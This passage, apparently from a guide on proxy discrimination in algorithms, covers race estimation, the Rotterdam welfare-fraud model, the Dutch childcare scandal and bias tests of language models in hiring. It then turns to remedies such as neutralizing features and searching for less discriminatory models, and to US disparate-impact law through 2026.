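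For the district in the example, the association is 1 − (0.72 + 0.72) / 1.72, or about 0.16, and the influence is 50%. This weak association was enough to produce a gap of 60 points, so a builder who uses this method should set a low threshold for association when influence is high.

The formula requires prediction in both directions because enough features taken together can nearly always predict race, and a test that counted this as proxy use would flag almost every model. Suppose a bank lends only in certain ZIP codes, and these include as many mostly Black areas as mostly White ones. A ZIP code could reveal race, but whether the bank lends there does not, so the method finds no proxy use.

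Inspecting the inside of a model can also reveal proxies whose effect has been hidden in its outputs. In another example from Datta and colleagues, a bank lends in White neighborhoods and hides the pattern by also making offers to people who have shown little interest in a loan and would probably decline. Its offers no longer correlate with race, so comparing outcomes reveals no disparity, but the code still contains the calculation that sorts neighborhoods. The method needs full access to the model, and Datta and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss a large number of weak proxies that matter only in combination.

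Finally, the builder asks whether the feature still predicts the outcome *within* each group. In the two-district example it doesn't. Loan officers approved 60% of group A in both the north and the south, so the district helps the model only by indicating the group. Prince and Schwarcz (2020) reserve the term *proxy discrimination* for cases like this, where a practice is useful to the firm at least partly because it tracks membership of a protected class. The firm doesn't have to intend this or even know about it.

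Most real features fall somewhere in between. Huang, Nourian and Griest (2021), in *Hidden Technical Debts for Fair Machine Learning in Financial Services*, note that in a widely used set of German credit records, a person's housing correlates both with their sex and with their credit risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 400 of 500 men own their homes and 400 of 500 women rent:

| | Men who default | Women who default | Everyone who defaults |
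|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | 10% | 20% | 12% |
| Renters | 12% | 22% | 20% |

Renters look 8 points riskier than owners overall, but only 2 points riskier within each sex. The other 6 points arise because most renters in these records are women. A model trained without sex will rate renters the full 8 points riskier, so a man who rents gets a higher risk score partly because most renters are women. Huang and colleagues warn that separating the two influences is very difficult in practice and sometimes almost impossible. Real data has many overlapping features, and the comparison needs enough people from each group in every category.

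A feature can pass this last check and still be unfair to use, because the check relies on the recorded outcome. If that label is biased within each group, the feature may predict only the bias.

### Estimating race from a name and an address

Many organizations can't run these checks because they don't know anyone's race. US lenders often don't collect it, and for some products federal law forbids them to. Analysts then estimate it with a method called *Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding*, which combines public statistics about names and neighborhoods. For each racial group, the analyst multiplies

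P(group | surname) × P(first name | group) × P(neighborhood | group)

and then divides by the total for all groups, so that the results add up to 100%. The surname figures come from the census and the first-name figures from mortgage applications. Cheng and colleagues give the inputs for a man called Michael Smith in one particular neighborhood, which lead to these estimates:

| Group | From the surname | Adding the first name | Adding the neighborhood |
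|---|---|---|---|
| White | 71% | 82% | 87% |
| Black | 23% | 15% | 0.4% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.9% | 0.6% | 11% |

The neighborhood changes the estimate of the person's race because an American Indian or Alaska Native is about 17 times as likely as a White person to live there, and almost no Black people live there. The method assumes that first name, surname and neighborhood are independent of one another among people of the same race, which is often false.

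The method is more accurate for some groups than others. It identified the right group for 86% of patients, but averaged across five groups, it correctly identified only 56% of a group's members. In earlier tests, it was less accurate for Black people, American Indians and Alaska Natives, and women. The census tables list only common surnames, so they leave out minorities' names more often. Cheng and colleagues got better results by training a model on the same inputs and patients' own answers. For American Indians and Alaska Natives, the AUC rose from 0.69 to 0.83. The standard method combines Asian patients with Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders. When Cheng and colleagues tried to separate the two groups, the trained model correctly identified 72% of the Asian patients but only 7% of the Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders.

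Mistakes like these distort the gap an auditor measures. An auditor who guessed each applicant's group from the district in the earlier example would be right 80% of the time. They would report approval rates of 56% and 44%, a gap of 12 points when the true gap is 20. An auditor can also overstate the gap. If loan officers had ignored the group and approved 70% of the north and 30% of the south, the true gap would be 24 points and the auditor would report 40. An estimate of race is useful for deciding where to look more closely, but nobody should treat it as a fact about an individual. An organization that can ask a sample of volunteers for their race should compare their answers with the estimates before relying on the estimates.

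### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to help decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version, and the city took over development in 2018. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes how journalists obtained the model, its code and its training data. They made more than 100 requests for information in a dozen countries, and of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam would share its code. The city refused to hand over the training data but accidentally left it in the source code of some charts.

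According to Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology*, the model used 315 features and 500 *decision trees*. Each tree applies up to nine questions to a person, such as whether they are female, and the answers determine a number. Training builds the trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it, and their combined result is a score between 0 and 1. The city ranked everyone by score and sent the top 10% for possible investigation, about 1,000 people a year on average. Some investigators visited homes, where they reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes.

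The features did not include race, ethnicity or place of birth, but about 20 of them concerned language. They covered how well a person spoke and wrote Dutch, whether they had met the language requirement for welfare, and which language they spoke. The last of these gave each of 265 languages a number. Half the people had a 0, and the city didn't know what 0 meant.

Another 54 features recorded caseworkers' impressions, including comments on a person's appearance. According to WIRED's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), the system turned any comment into a 1 and a blank into a 0. A note that someone "shows no desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect as a note that they did show that desire. The caseworkers' manual didn't mention that their notes would go into a fraud score.

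The reporters tested each feature in two ways. They compared people in the training data who had a characteristic with those who didn't. They also made two copies of the dataset, gave everyone the characteristic in one and nobody in the other, and scored both. The second comparison isolates the feature's own effect, and the two results can differ a great deal. Parents appeared in the high-risk group 1.7 times as often as their share of the data would suggest. When the reporters changed only the number of children, the figure for parents of one child was 1.09, so most of the excess came from other features that tend to go with having children.

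Language alone had a large effect. The model flagged 2.2 times as many people when the reporters set everyone's Dutch to poor as when they set it to good. It flagged 1.25 times as many when the data described everyone as women rather than men. However, Turkish speakers, like Dutch speakers, were underrepresented in the high-risk group, so not every result showed migrants being flagged more often.

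WIRED shows how small changes add up. A typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam ranks 16,815th on a list where roughly everyone above 27,000 risks an investigation. The reporters changed his details step by step:

| Change | Places moved | New rank |
|---|---|---|
| A woman instead of a man | 4,542 | 21,357 |
| Has two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
| Single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
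| Struggles to pay bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |

Starting again from the same man, they made him an Arabic speaker who spoke no Dutch (3,396 places), moved him to a shared apartment in a mostly migrant neighborhood (5,245) and had a caseworker doubt that he would find a job (3,290). These changes took him to 28,746. Because the trees combine features, each change might have a larger or smaller effect if made in a different order or for a different person.

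The training data came from 12,707 past investigations. About half of these had found a violation, compared with around 21% in a random sample of recipients. The city had also investigated people because of anonymous tips, or because they belonged to a category it was checking that year, such as all men in one ZIP code. This mixture can create a false difference between groups. Suppose that 21% of both men and women break a rule, and that tips are right 60% of the time. Suppose also that half of the women in the data but only a tenth of the men were investigated because of tips, and the rest were chosen at random. About 41% of the women and 25% of the men in the data will then have violations. A model trained on this data will rate women as riskier, although they break the rule no more often than men.

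The sample also included only 52 recipients under 27, while a representative sample would have had about 880. Yet age was the model's most important feature, and being young raised the score.

The language features were harder to judge because the label counted honest mistakes as violations along with deliberate fraud. The city said that many violations occurred because recipients often didn't understand their duty to report small changes. People who read Dutch poorly probably make more of these mistakes. If so, language would predict the label even within an ethnic group, and would pass the last of the checks above, without helping the city identify who was cheating.

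The model was also not very accurate. The city's evaluation found it was 50% better than picking people at random. With a violation rate of 21%, that would mean finding violations by about 32% of the people it flagged. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the results, called it "essentially random guessing". That is too harsh if the city's figure is right, but a small improvement on chance is a weak reason to search people's homes.

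The reporters had strong evidence of how the model used each feature. But they never got the outcomes of individual investigations, so they couldn't compare error rates between groups or find out whether groups with higher scores, such as people with poor Dutch, broke the rules more often. They also ran their tests on the unrepresentative training data and on only one year's version of the model.

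Rotterdam had written code to test whether the model flagged some groups more often than others. The city never ran that code, but it ran similar tests and found that the model did. It changed the model's features four times and removed some proxies for ethnicity, then suspended the model in 2021 after a critical outside review. The city accepted the reporters' overall findings and agreed that the Dutch-language features were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, but pointed out that some residents born in the Netherlands also read poorly. It was working on a replacement and conceded that no such model could be completely free of bias.

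### Nationality in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authorities, who pay childcare benefits, used a more direct stand-in for ethnicity. In 2013 they adopted a model that scored applications for the risk of errors. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model, drawing mainly on an investigation by the national data protection regulator. The authorities developed it by comparing correct and incorrect past applications. The model assigned points for several dozen risk factors, including "Dutch citizenship: yes/no".

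The system approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to a civil servant, who could label them fraudulent. The civil servant saw the score but not the reasons for it, so they could not know that an applicant's nationality had contributed to it.

The government told Amnesty that considering citizenship did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty correctly replied that a score that depends on whether someone is Dutch depends on nationality, even if it treats all foreigners alike. Its further claim that the model amounted to racial profiling relies on the link between citizenship and ethnicity. That link is loose, since many Dutch citizens belong to ethnic minorities and some foreigners don't, but the correlation is much stronger than chance would produce. In a separate check, officials treated nationality as a sign of organized fraud.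 After an alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants.

The authorities suspended benefits during an investigation and could demand back large sums because of a missing signature or a late payment. Families fell into debt, and some lost their homes. The entire cabinet resigned in January 2021. By the middle of that year, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims, and the government had promised at least €30,000 to each person it had wrongly accused.

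Amnesty acknowledges that the model was only one cause of the scandal. Harsh repayment rules would have ruined people however officials had selected them. But the authorities added points for lacking Dutch citizenship, which made those rules fall more heavily on foreigners. Amnesty doesn't report how many points they added, so we can't tell from its account how many families would have escaped without those points.

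### College default rates at a student lender

A lender can also use a feature that describes an applicant's classmates rather than the applicant. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by Massachusetts, according to the state Attorney General's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). One claim concerned the *Cohort Default Rate*, the US Department of Education's measure of how often each college's former students default on their loans.

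Until September 2017, Earnest counted the default rate at an applicant's college toward their score for refinancing student loans, according to its settlement with the Massachusetts Attorney General, the *Assurance of Discontinuance*. Applicants with higher scores got better interest rates. Two nurses with the same salary, debts and payment history could get different offers because one had gone to a college where more students defaulted. Defaults depend partly on how much help graduates' families can give, and Black and Hispanic students are not spread evenly across colleges. The state alleged that the feature made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than White applicants to be penalized.

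People chose the features and weights in that model, so proxy features don't require machine learning. But the state also alleged that Earnest designed a later model, for new student loans, at least partly to copy the first model's decisions. A proxy can still have an effect after it is removed if the old decisions are used as training labels.

The state also claimed that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact. Applicants were unlikely to spot the problem themselves, because the menu of reasons employees could choose for refusing an applicant did not always include the educational features.

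Earnest denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them. The settlement doesn't include the size of the gap, or whether a college's default rate still predicted repayment among borrowers of the same race with similar incomes. If the rate did predict repayment among those borrowers, Earnest would have had an argument for using it. The company agreed to stop using both the default rate and a ranking of colleges.

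### Names and dialects in language models

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can screen job applicants by reading ordinary text. Nobody chooses the features, so a name, a club or a turn of phrase may become a proxy. Researchers usually test for this by giving a model the same résumé under different names, a method economists have long used on human employers.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, ran such a test on models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They found that a simple instruction not to discriminate, which earlier work had suggested was enough to remove any difference, stopped working when the prompt included realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to accept only the best 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by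 up to 12%, and wherever a difference appeared, it favored Black over White candidates and women over men. The models could also infer race from a college affiliation when the résumé gave no other sign of it. Their written reasoning didn't mention race, so an employer would not have found the bias by reading it.

Other experiments have found similar results for women but different results for race. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025), five models scored about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs, with the names assigned at random. The models gave higher scores to women, but lower scores to Black men than to equally qualified White men. At a typical cut-off, the differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

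Rozado (2025), in *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, asked 22 models to choose between a man and a woman for jobs in 70 professions, swapping the names so that each résumé appeared under both. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. When they scored each résumé separately, women's average was only negligibly higher. An employer who has a model score candidates one at a time might therefore miss a clear bias that appears when the same model compares them.

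*Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025), by contrast, used real job advertisements and asked medium-sized open models whether to interview a man or an equally qualified woman. Most of the models favored men, especially for better-paid jobs. The experiment stated each candidate's sex, so it didn't test whether the models relied on proxies for it.

Earlier systems gave different results. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three models that rank résumés by how closely they match a job description, rather than make hiring decisions. The models favored White-associated names in 85% of comparisons and female-associated names in 11%. Veldanda and colleagues (2023) asked chatbots to match résumés to types of job and found little difference by race or sex, but some by pregnancy and political affiliation. The 85% figure does not indicate a larger effect than the 12% above, because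 the two measure different things.

The results for dialect are more consistent. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave models the same content in African American English and in standard American English. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard American English. Training the models to describe Black people positively when asked directly had not removed the effect. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) found a similar bias in every model it tested. Telling a model that someone spoke a dialect increased the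 bias more than the use of dialect did.

Developers may have trained their models more heavily on the best-known tests, which use names and stated identities, than on dialect. That would explain why names now help women and sometimes Black candidates while dialect still counts against its speakers, but these experiments don't establish that this is the cause. Names are also an imperfect test of race because they suggest social class and age as well.

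An employer can't assume that a published result applies to its own system, because developers have already replaced most of the models in these experiments, and the direction of the bias has varied with the model, the prompt and the task. The employer can easily repeat the test by taking a few hundred real résumés, changing only the names, colleges or phrasing, and running them through the exact prompt and cut-off it plans to use.

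## Deciding what to do about a proxy feature

A builder who finds a feature that stands in for race or sex can delete it, replace it with whatever it stands for, or keep it and limit its influence. They can also leave the features alone and look for an equally accurate model that treats the groups more evenly. If the feature does harm only because it predicts a biased label, the builder should change the label first. Some of these remedies work best when the builder can use the protected attribute itself in training, which many US lenders believe the law forbids.

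### Deleting the feature

Deleting a proxy feature takes little work, is easy to explain and is unlikely to cause legal trouble. It is the right choice when the feature gives the model little information except which group someone belongs to, as the district did in the two-district example.

US lenders routinely delete features. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators. One regulator said lenders often keep red, yellow and green lists of features. They ban the red ones, study the yellow ones further, and use the green ones, which have a clear link to credit. If a finished model still produces a gap between groups, most of the lenders described in the interviews remove one feature at a time and retrain to see whether the gap narrows.

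Removing one feature at a time can miss proxies that overlap. If income and rent carry the same information about race, removing only one changes little, because the retrained model relies on the other.

Deleting a proxy feature can also discard far more than its proxy effect. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie, 2020) studied 264,379 cases of Black and White men released before trial in New York City. One input, a drunk-driving charge, was three times as common among the White men as among the Black men. In a model that included race, this charge lowered the predicted chance of missing a court date by 6.4 percentage points. In a model without race, it lowered the chance by 7.2 points, so only 0.8 points came from the charge standing in for race. Deleting the feature would also remove the 6.4 points that had nothing to do with race.

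### Replacing the feature with what it stands for

In US lawsuits in the 1980s over car insurance prices, the plaintiffs argued that women cost insurers less because they drove less. Barry and Charpentier (2022) explain in *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance* that, on this view, insurers should have based prices on mileage instead of sex.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each mile costs the insurer 4 cents, and that men drive 12,000 miles a year on average and women 8,000. If the insurer prices by sex, it charges men $480 and women $320. A man who drives 8,000 miles pays $160 too much, and a woman who drives 12,000 pays $160 too little. Pricing by mileage corrects both errors. Men still pay more on average, but each man can lower his bill by driving less.

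This remedy can make a model both fairer and more accurate, but the better measure is often expensive or intrusive to collect. For example, drivers may not want an insurer to track their cars.

It can also be hard to tell what a proxy stands for. Many US car insurers use credit scores, which predict their losses. Barry and Charpentier describe hearings at which insurers said that a good score reflected careful behavior. Public representatives replied that the scores predicted whether people would file a claim after an accident, not whether they would have one, which suggested that the scores measured wealth. A builder can test a proposed replacement by adding it to the model along with the proxy. If mileage explains the difference in claims between men and women, sex should no longer help to predict claims once the model includes mileage.

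### Training with the protected attribute and then neutralizing it

Matthews passes on Rich Caruana's advice to leave a protected attribute in during training and afterward remove what the model learned from it. Caruana warns that removing the attribute before training makes any remaining bias harder to notice and correct. He also recommends keeping suspicious medical features until training is over.

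Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, developed a way to do this and tried it on data from a US program for unemployed workers. The housing example from the previous section shows how it works. Most of the men in that example own their homes, most of the women rent, and women default more often:

| | Men's true default rate | Women's true default rate | Prediction without sex | Prediction after neutralizing sex |
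|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | 10% | 20% | 12% | 15% |
| Renters | 12% | 22% | 20% | 17% |

The builder first trains a model on both housing and sex, which gives

risk = 10% + 2% (if the person rents) + 10% (if the person is a woman).

The weight on renting is now 2 points, its effect within each sex, instead of the 8 points it would have in a model trained without sex. To make predictions, the builder ignores each person's own sex and gives everyone half of the 10 points, because half the sample is women. Owners get a prediction of 10% + 5% = 15%, and renters get 17%. A man and a woman with the same housing get the same prediction, and a man who rents no longer gets a higher prediction because most renters are women. In a more complicated model, where the effect of one feature depends on another, the builder can predict each person's risk once as a man and once as a woman and average the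 two.

Neutralizing sex makes the average predictions for men and women less accurate. Men's average prediction is now 15.4%, although only 10.4% of them default, and women's is 16.6%, although 21.6% default. Leaving sex out would have given 13.6% and 18.4%, which are closer to the actual rates. A lender that sets interest rates from the neutralized predictions overcharges men and undercharges women on average. Whether that is fair depends partly on why women default more often. If they do so because earlier lenders gave them worse terms, the lender has a good reason not to charge them more for it.

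Neutralizing race does not repair a feature that is itself unfair. If police arrest Black people more readily, a criminal record means something different for a Black defendant than for a White one. Yang and Dobbie therefore suggest a second version, which learns how features relate to the outcome from White defendants only and then applies those weights to everyone. They compare the versions on 100 imaginary defendants, using only race and criminal record to predict who will miss a court date:

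| Model | Weight on a criminal record | Average prediction for White defendants | Average prediction for Black defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses race | 54.1 points | 20% | 80% |
| Leaves race out | 70.7 points | 32% | 67% |
| Neutralizes race | 54.1 points | 37% | 64% |
| Learns from White defendants only | 66.6 points | 20% | 53% |

Neutralizing race removes the part of a record's weight that came from race, but the model still predicts a gap of 27 points because more of the Black defendants in the example have a record. Yang and Dobbie report that, on the New York data, both methods substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained compared with commonly used algorithms.

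### Constraining the training

The builder can also change what training tries to achieve. Ordinary training minimizes the average error. With a constraint, it minimizes something like

average error + *λ* × |approval rate in group A − approval rate in group B|.

The builder chooses *λ*. Setting it to zero gives ordinary training, and a larger value allows more errors in order to reduce the gap. Nobody has to identify the proxies, which is useful when a dataset has hundreds of weak ones.

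A badly chosen constraint can hurt the people it is meant to help. Coots and colleagues give an example from lung cancer screening, where a scan is likely to do more good than harm for people whose risk is above about 2%. In the data they used, 74% of Black people, 62% of White people, 36% of Hispanic people and 35% of Asian people were above that threshold. To scan 62% of every group, doctors would have to use a threshold of about 2.6% for Black people and 1.2% for Asian and Hispanic people. Black people with a risk between 2% and 2.6% would then miss a scan that would probably help them, while many Asian and Hispanic people would have scans likely to do them more harm than good.

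This argument is strong if the risk estimates are right. But if a biased label makes one group look less ill than it is, part of the gap in estimated risk is an error, and a constraint may bring decisions closer to what people need. The builder needs outside evidence about the label to know whether it is biased in this way.

### Searching among equally accurate models

Two models can be equally accurate and treat groups differently, because they make different mistakes. Suppose that 500 people from each of two groups apply for a loan and that 400 in each group would repay. Two models both refuse everyone who would default, and both wrongly refuse 100 people who would have repaid:

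| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People wrongly refused in group A | 20 | 50 |
| People wrongly refused in group B | 80 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Approval rate in group A | 76% | 70% |
| Approval rate in group B | 64% | 70% |

Training that counts only errors does not favor either model. The model the lender gets may depend on random choices, such as which records go into the training set and the order in which the program reads them. The lender can therefore train many models with different random choices, keep those that are accurate enough, and use the one with the smallest gap. US lawyers and researchers call this a search for a *less discriminatory algorithm*.

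Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, tested the idea by training about 4 million models on public data about income, employment and mortgages. Among models of the same type trained on the same data, the gap in selection rates often varied by about 20%, while accuracy varied by less than 5% in almost every case. Choosing the model with the smallest gap usually reduced accuracy only slightly. The main exception was one type of model on the mortgage data, where that choice could reduce accuracy by about 5%.

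The returns from such a search shrink quickly, though critics object that it never ends because the next model might always be better. If the models are independent random draws, the chance that a new one beats the best of the previous *n* is 1/(*n* + 1), or under 2% after 60 models. In these tests, each new model after about the 60th reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percent on average. Under a stopping rule from Hays and colleagues, the firm calculates an upper limit on how much one more model is likely to reduce the gap, and stops when a reduction of that size would not be worth the cost of training the model. The firm can show the calculation to a court as evidence that it searched properly.

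These results probably overstate what a large lender would gain. Each model was trained on a sample of at most 3,000 people, but lenders may have millions of records, and models trained on more data tend to differ less. The smallest gap in a test is also partly due to luck, so the lender should measure that model's gap again on fresh data.

Varying only the random choices also searches a narrow range of models. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes comparing different types of model as a low-effort first step, using mortgage lending as its example. A few of the lenders that Black and colleagues heard about build thousands of models with different designs, then pick the fairest one whose performance is within 1% or 2% of the best.

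Many lenders accept much less than that. One vendor described modelers who treated a change of 0.000001 in the AUC as meaningful. Another pointed out that firms may let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or even 5% before they retrain it, and asked why they wouldn't accept the same loss to reduce a disparity. A firm that tolerates a 2.5% loss for its own convenience can't easily claim that a smaller loss to reduce a disparity would ruin its business.

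### Using race in medical formulas

The methods above try to stop a protected attribute from affecting predictions, but in medicine, some researchers want formulas to use each patient's race. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* describes both sides. Opponents say that race is a social category, and that using it in a formula makes it look like a biological fact and judges individuals by the average of their group. Supporters say that leaving it out can make predictions less accurate for everyone and harm minorities the most.

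The best evidence for using race concerns the quality of medical records. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) covers 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black. A family history of colorectal cancer normally indicates a higher risk. Black participants developed the cancer slightly more often than White participants, but a smaller share reported a family history of it (5.9%, against 8.4%). They were also more likely not to know their family history (7.2%, against 4.4%). The lack of a reported family history was therefore weaker evidence of low risk for Black participants than for White participants.

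White participants who reported a family history had 1.74 times the odds of developing the cancer within ten years, but family history made no measurable difference among Black participants. A formula without race has to use one weight for everyone, and its weight of about 1.26 was too low for White participants and too high for Black ones. Overall, the formula underestimated Black participants' risk and overestimated White participants' risk. A formula that included race and let family history count differently for each group was better calibrated for both. Black people made up 74.4% of the half of participants it rated most at risk, compared with 66.1% for the formula without race. If doctors had used the formulas to choose whom to screen, dropping race would have reduced the number of Black people screened.

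The gain in ranking patients was tiny. The AUC for Black participants rose from 0.608 to 0.611, and neither formula predicts well who will get the cancer. Zink and colleagues found similar results when they coded family history in other ways and when they accounted for income, education and insurance, so poor records are a plausible explanation, though probably not the only one. They also warn that using race can make things worse if the label is biased. Zink told the journalist Jyoti Madhusoodanan, in *New study suggests that sometimes, a race-based algorithm could improve health equity*, that the adjustment might be unnecessary for a patient who is sure of their family history. If doctors asked every patient carefully about family history, they would need the adjustment less.

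The formula for estimating kidney function is the best-known case on the other side. Doctors judge kidney function by how fast the kidneys filter blood, which is hard to measure directly, so they estimate it from blood creatinine, age and sex. Until recently, the usual formulas also included race. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, they raised the estimate for Black patients by about 16%, based on the conjecture that Black Americans have more creatinine because they have more muscle.

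A higher estimate means healthier kidneys, so the adjustment could delay a diagnosis or a place on the transplant list. US patients can start to build up waiting time for a transplant when their estimate falls to 20. A Black patient whose estimate would have been 18 without the adjustment got 20.9 and could not yet start building up that time.

Many hospitals responded by giving Black patients the estimate that the formula produced for everyone else. Coots and colleagues report that this slightly increased diagnoses of chronic kidney disease among Black adults. The US transplant network also told hospitals in January 2023 to give Black patients credit for the waiting time they had lost. By early 2024, more than 14,000 people had received an average of about two years of credit.

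But simply dropping race made the formula less accurate. Coots and colleagues point out that the old formulas were largely accurate on average for both Black and other patients, but usually underestimate Black patients' kidney function without the race adjustment. Some people may therefore have received a diagnosis or treatment they didn't need. The critics also have a point, because a formula that is accurate for a group on average can still be wrong about a Black patient with little muscle.

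Researchers largely settled whether to use race by replacing it with a better measurement. A newer formula for kidney function uses cystatin C, a substance in the blood, and is approximately calibrated for Black and other patients without using race. The PREVENT equations for heart disease also omit race and include a measure of how deprived the patient's neighborhood is.

When no such measurement exists, the builder should find out how many decisions race would change. Coots and colleagues used a survey of about 18,000 people to build two simple models of diabetes risk, one with race and one without. The model without race was badly calibrated. It underestimated the risk for Asian people and overestimated it for White people. Yet 94% of people got the same advice from both models about whether to have a blood test. Most of the others were close to the cut-off, where a test does about as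 much good as harm. Using race improved the overall benefit of screening by only an estimated 0.2%, and a clinic could reasonably decide this isn't worth the risk of stigma. Adding race to a formula makes more sense when it changes many decisions and nobody can collect the missing information.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact in US law

US law restricts both *disparate treatment*, which means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, and *disparate impact*, which means disproportionately harming a protected group through a practice that looks neutral. If a practice has a disparate impact, the firm has to show that it serves a real business need. Even then, the firm can lose if it refused an alternative that would have met the same need with a smaller disparity. That rule is the legal basis for the search described above. Hays and colleagues note that there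 has never been a settled legal rule on how much extra cost a firm must accept. In 2020, the US housing department said that an alternative must not impose "materially greater costs", but in 2023 it said that some extra cost was acceptable.

The two rules conflict, because a firm usually has to look at race to reduce a disparate impact, and looking at race may seem like disparate treatment. Black and colleagues found that many lenders deal with this by keeping data on race away from the people who build models and having a separate team test the finished model. One engineer said that modelers whose model failed the test would be told to change it, without seeing the analysis that would have shown them how. Another lender lets its modelers use a tool that estimates a model's disparity, but limits the number of runs, because with enough runs they could work out people's race.

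The more a remedy uses race, the greater the legal risk to a US lender:

| Remedy | Where the protected attribute comes in | Risk of a disparate-treatment claim |
|---|---|---|
| Delete or replace the feature | Only in finding the proxy | Low |
| Search among equally accurate models | In comparing finished models | Fairly low |
| Neutralize the attribute, or constrain training | In training, but not in scoring individuals | Disputed |
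| Use the attribute in the prediction | In every person's score | High |

Scholars disagree about neutralizing. Prince and Schwarcz suggest that lawmakers could require firms to use models that isolate the predictive power of acceptable features. They concede that the process discriminates by race during training to prevent discrimination later. Yang and Dobbie reply that it should be lawful, even for governments, because two people who differ only in race get the same score. Yang and Dobbie's argument is sensible, but they knew of nobody who used either of their methods. A lender that tried one would be taking a legal risk.

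The law most clearly forbids the statistical remedy in the last row. Suppose a lender's records of past rent payments are less complete for Black applicants than for White ones. Zink and colleagues found the same problem with family history, and the statistical remedy is again to let the feature count differently for each group. But a lender that gave its model each applicant's race would break the law, even if this made the predictions more accurate for Black applicants. The lender can try to complete the records instead.

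Courts have treated sex less strictly in criminal justice. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, to consider a defendant's sex, because a tool that ignored sex would misclassify both men and women.

### The retreat from disparate impact since 2025

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact rules as far as the law allows. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles workplace discrimination complaints, then stopped pursuing disparate-impact complaints. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organizations that receive federal money.

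The largest change for lenders was an April 2026 rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main US law against discrimination in lending, does not cover disparate impact. The law firm Venable reports in *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) that the rule was due to take effect on July 21, 2026, and that the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact when it inspected lenders. The bureau now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

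The bureau argues that the Act never mentions disparate impact and lacks the wording about effects found in other laws, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). Black and colleagues point out that courts have consistently read the Act as covering disparate impact. Advocacy groups and private companies sued over the rule in May 2026. Written arguments won't finish until January 12, 2027, Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports, so the question was still open in late 2026.

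Neither the order nor the rule repeals a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and in 2015 the Supreme Court held that people can sue over it under the Fair Housing Act, which also covers mortgages. So private lawsuits are still possible, as is enforcement under state law.

The loss of federal inspections may still matter more than these remaining rights. Black and colleagues' interviewees said that inspections did much more than the fear of lawsuits to make lenders test their models and look for fairer ones. One lawyer said that their firm would not review its models for discrimination without the legal risk. Lenders that no longer worry about inspections may stop looking for fairer models.

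### Mobley v. Workday and Colorado's AI law

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He said that more than 100 employers using its screening tools had turned him down. Workday argued that the employers had made the decisions. In July 2024, a federal court in California allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025, it preliminarily allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim, which rests on disparate impact. The rulings didn't decide whether the tools discriminated, but they mean that a vendor can't assume only its customers will be sued.

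Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI discrimination in 2024. As passed, it required developers and users of AI systems for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, including disparate impact. It also specified that testing a system to find or reduce discrimination does not itself count as discrimination. That provision would ease the worry that keeps lenders' modelers away from data on race. An attempt to rewrite the law failed in May 2025, and in August the legislature delayed its start from February 1 to June 30, 2026. In December 2025, the president singled it out for criticism in an executive order. Anyone planning to rely on the law should check its current text and starting date.

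### Indirect discrimination and the EU AI Act

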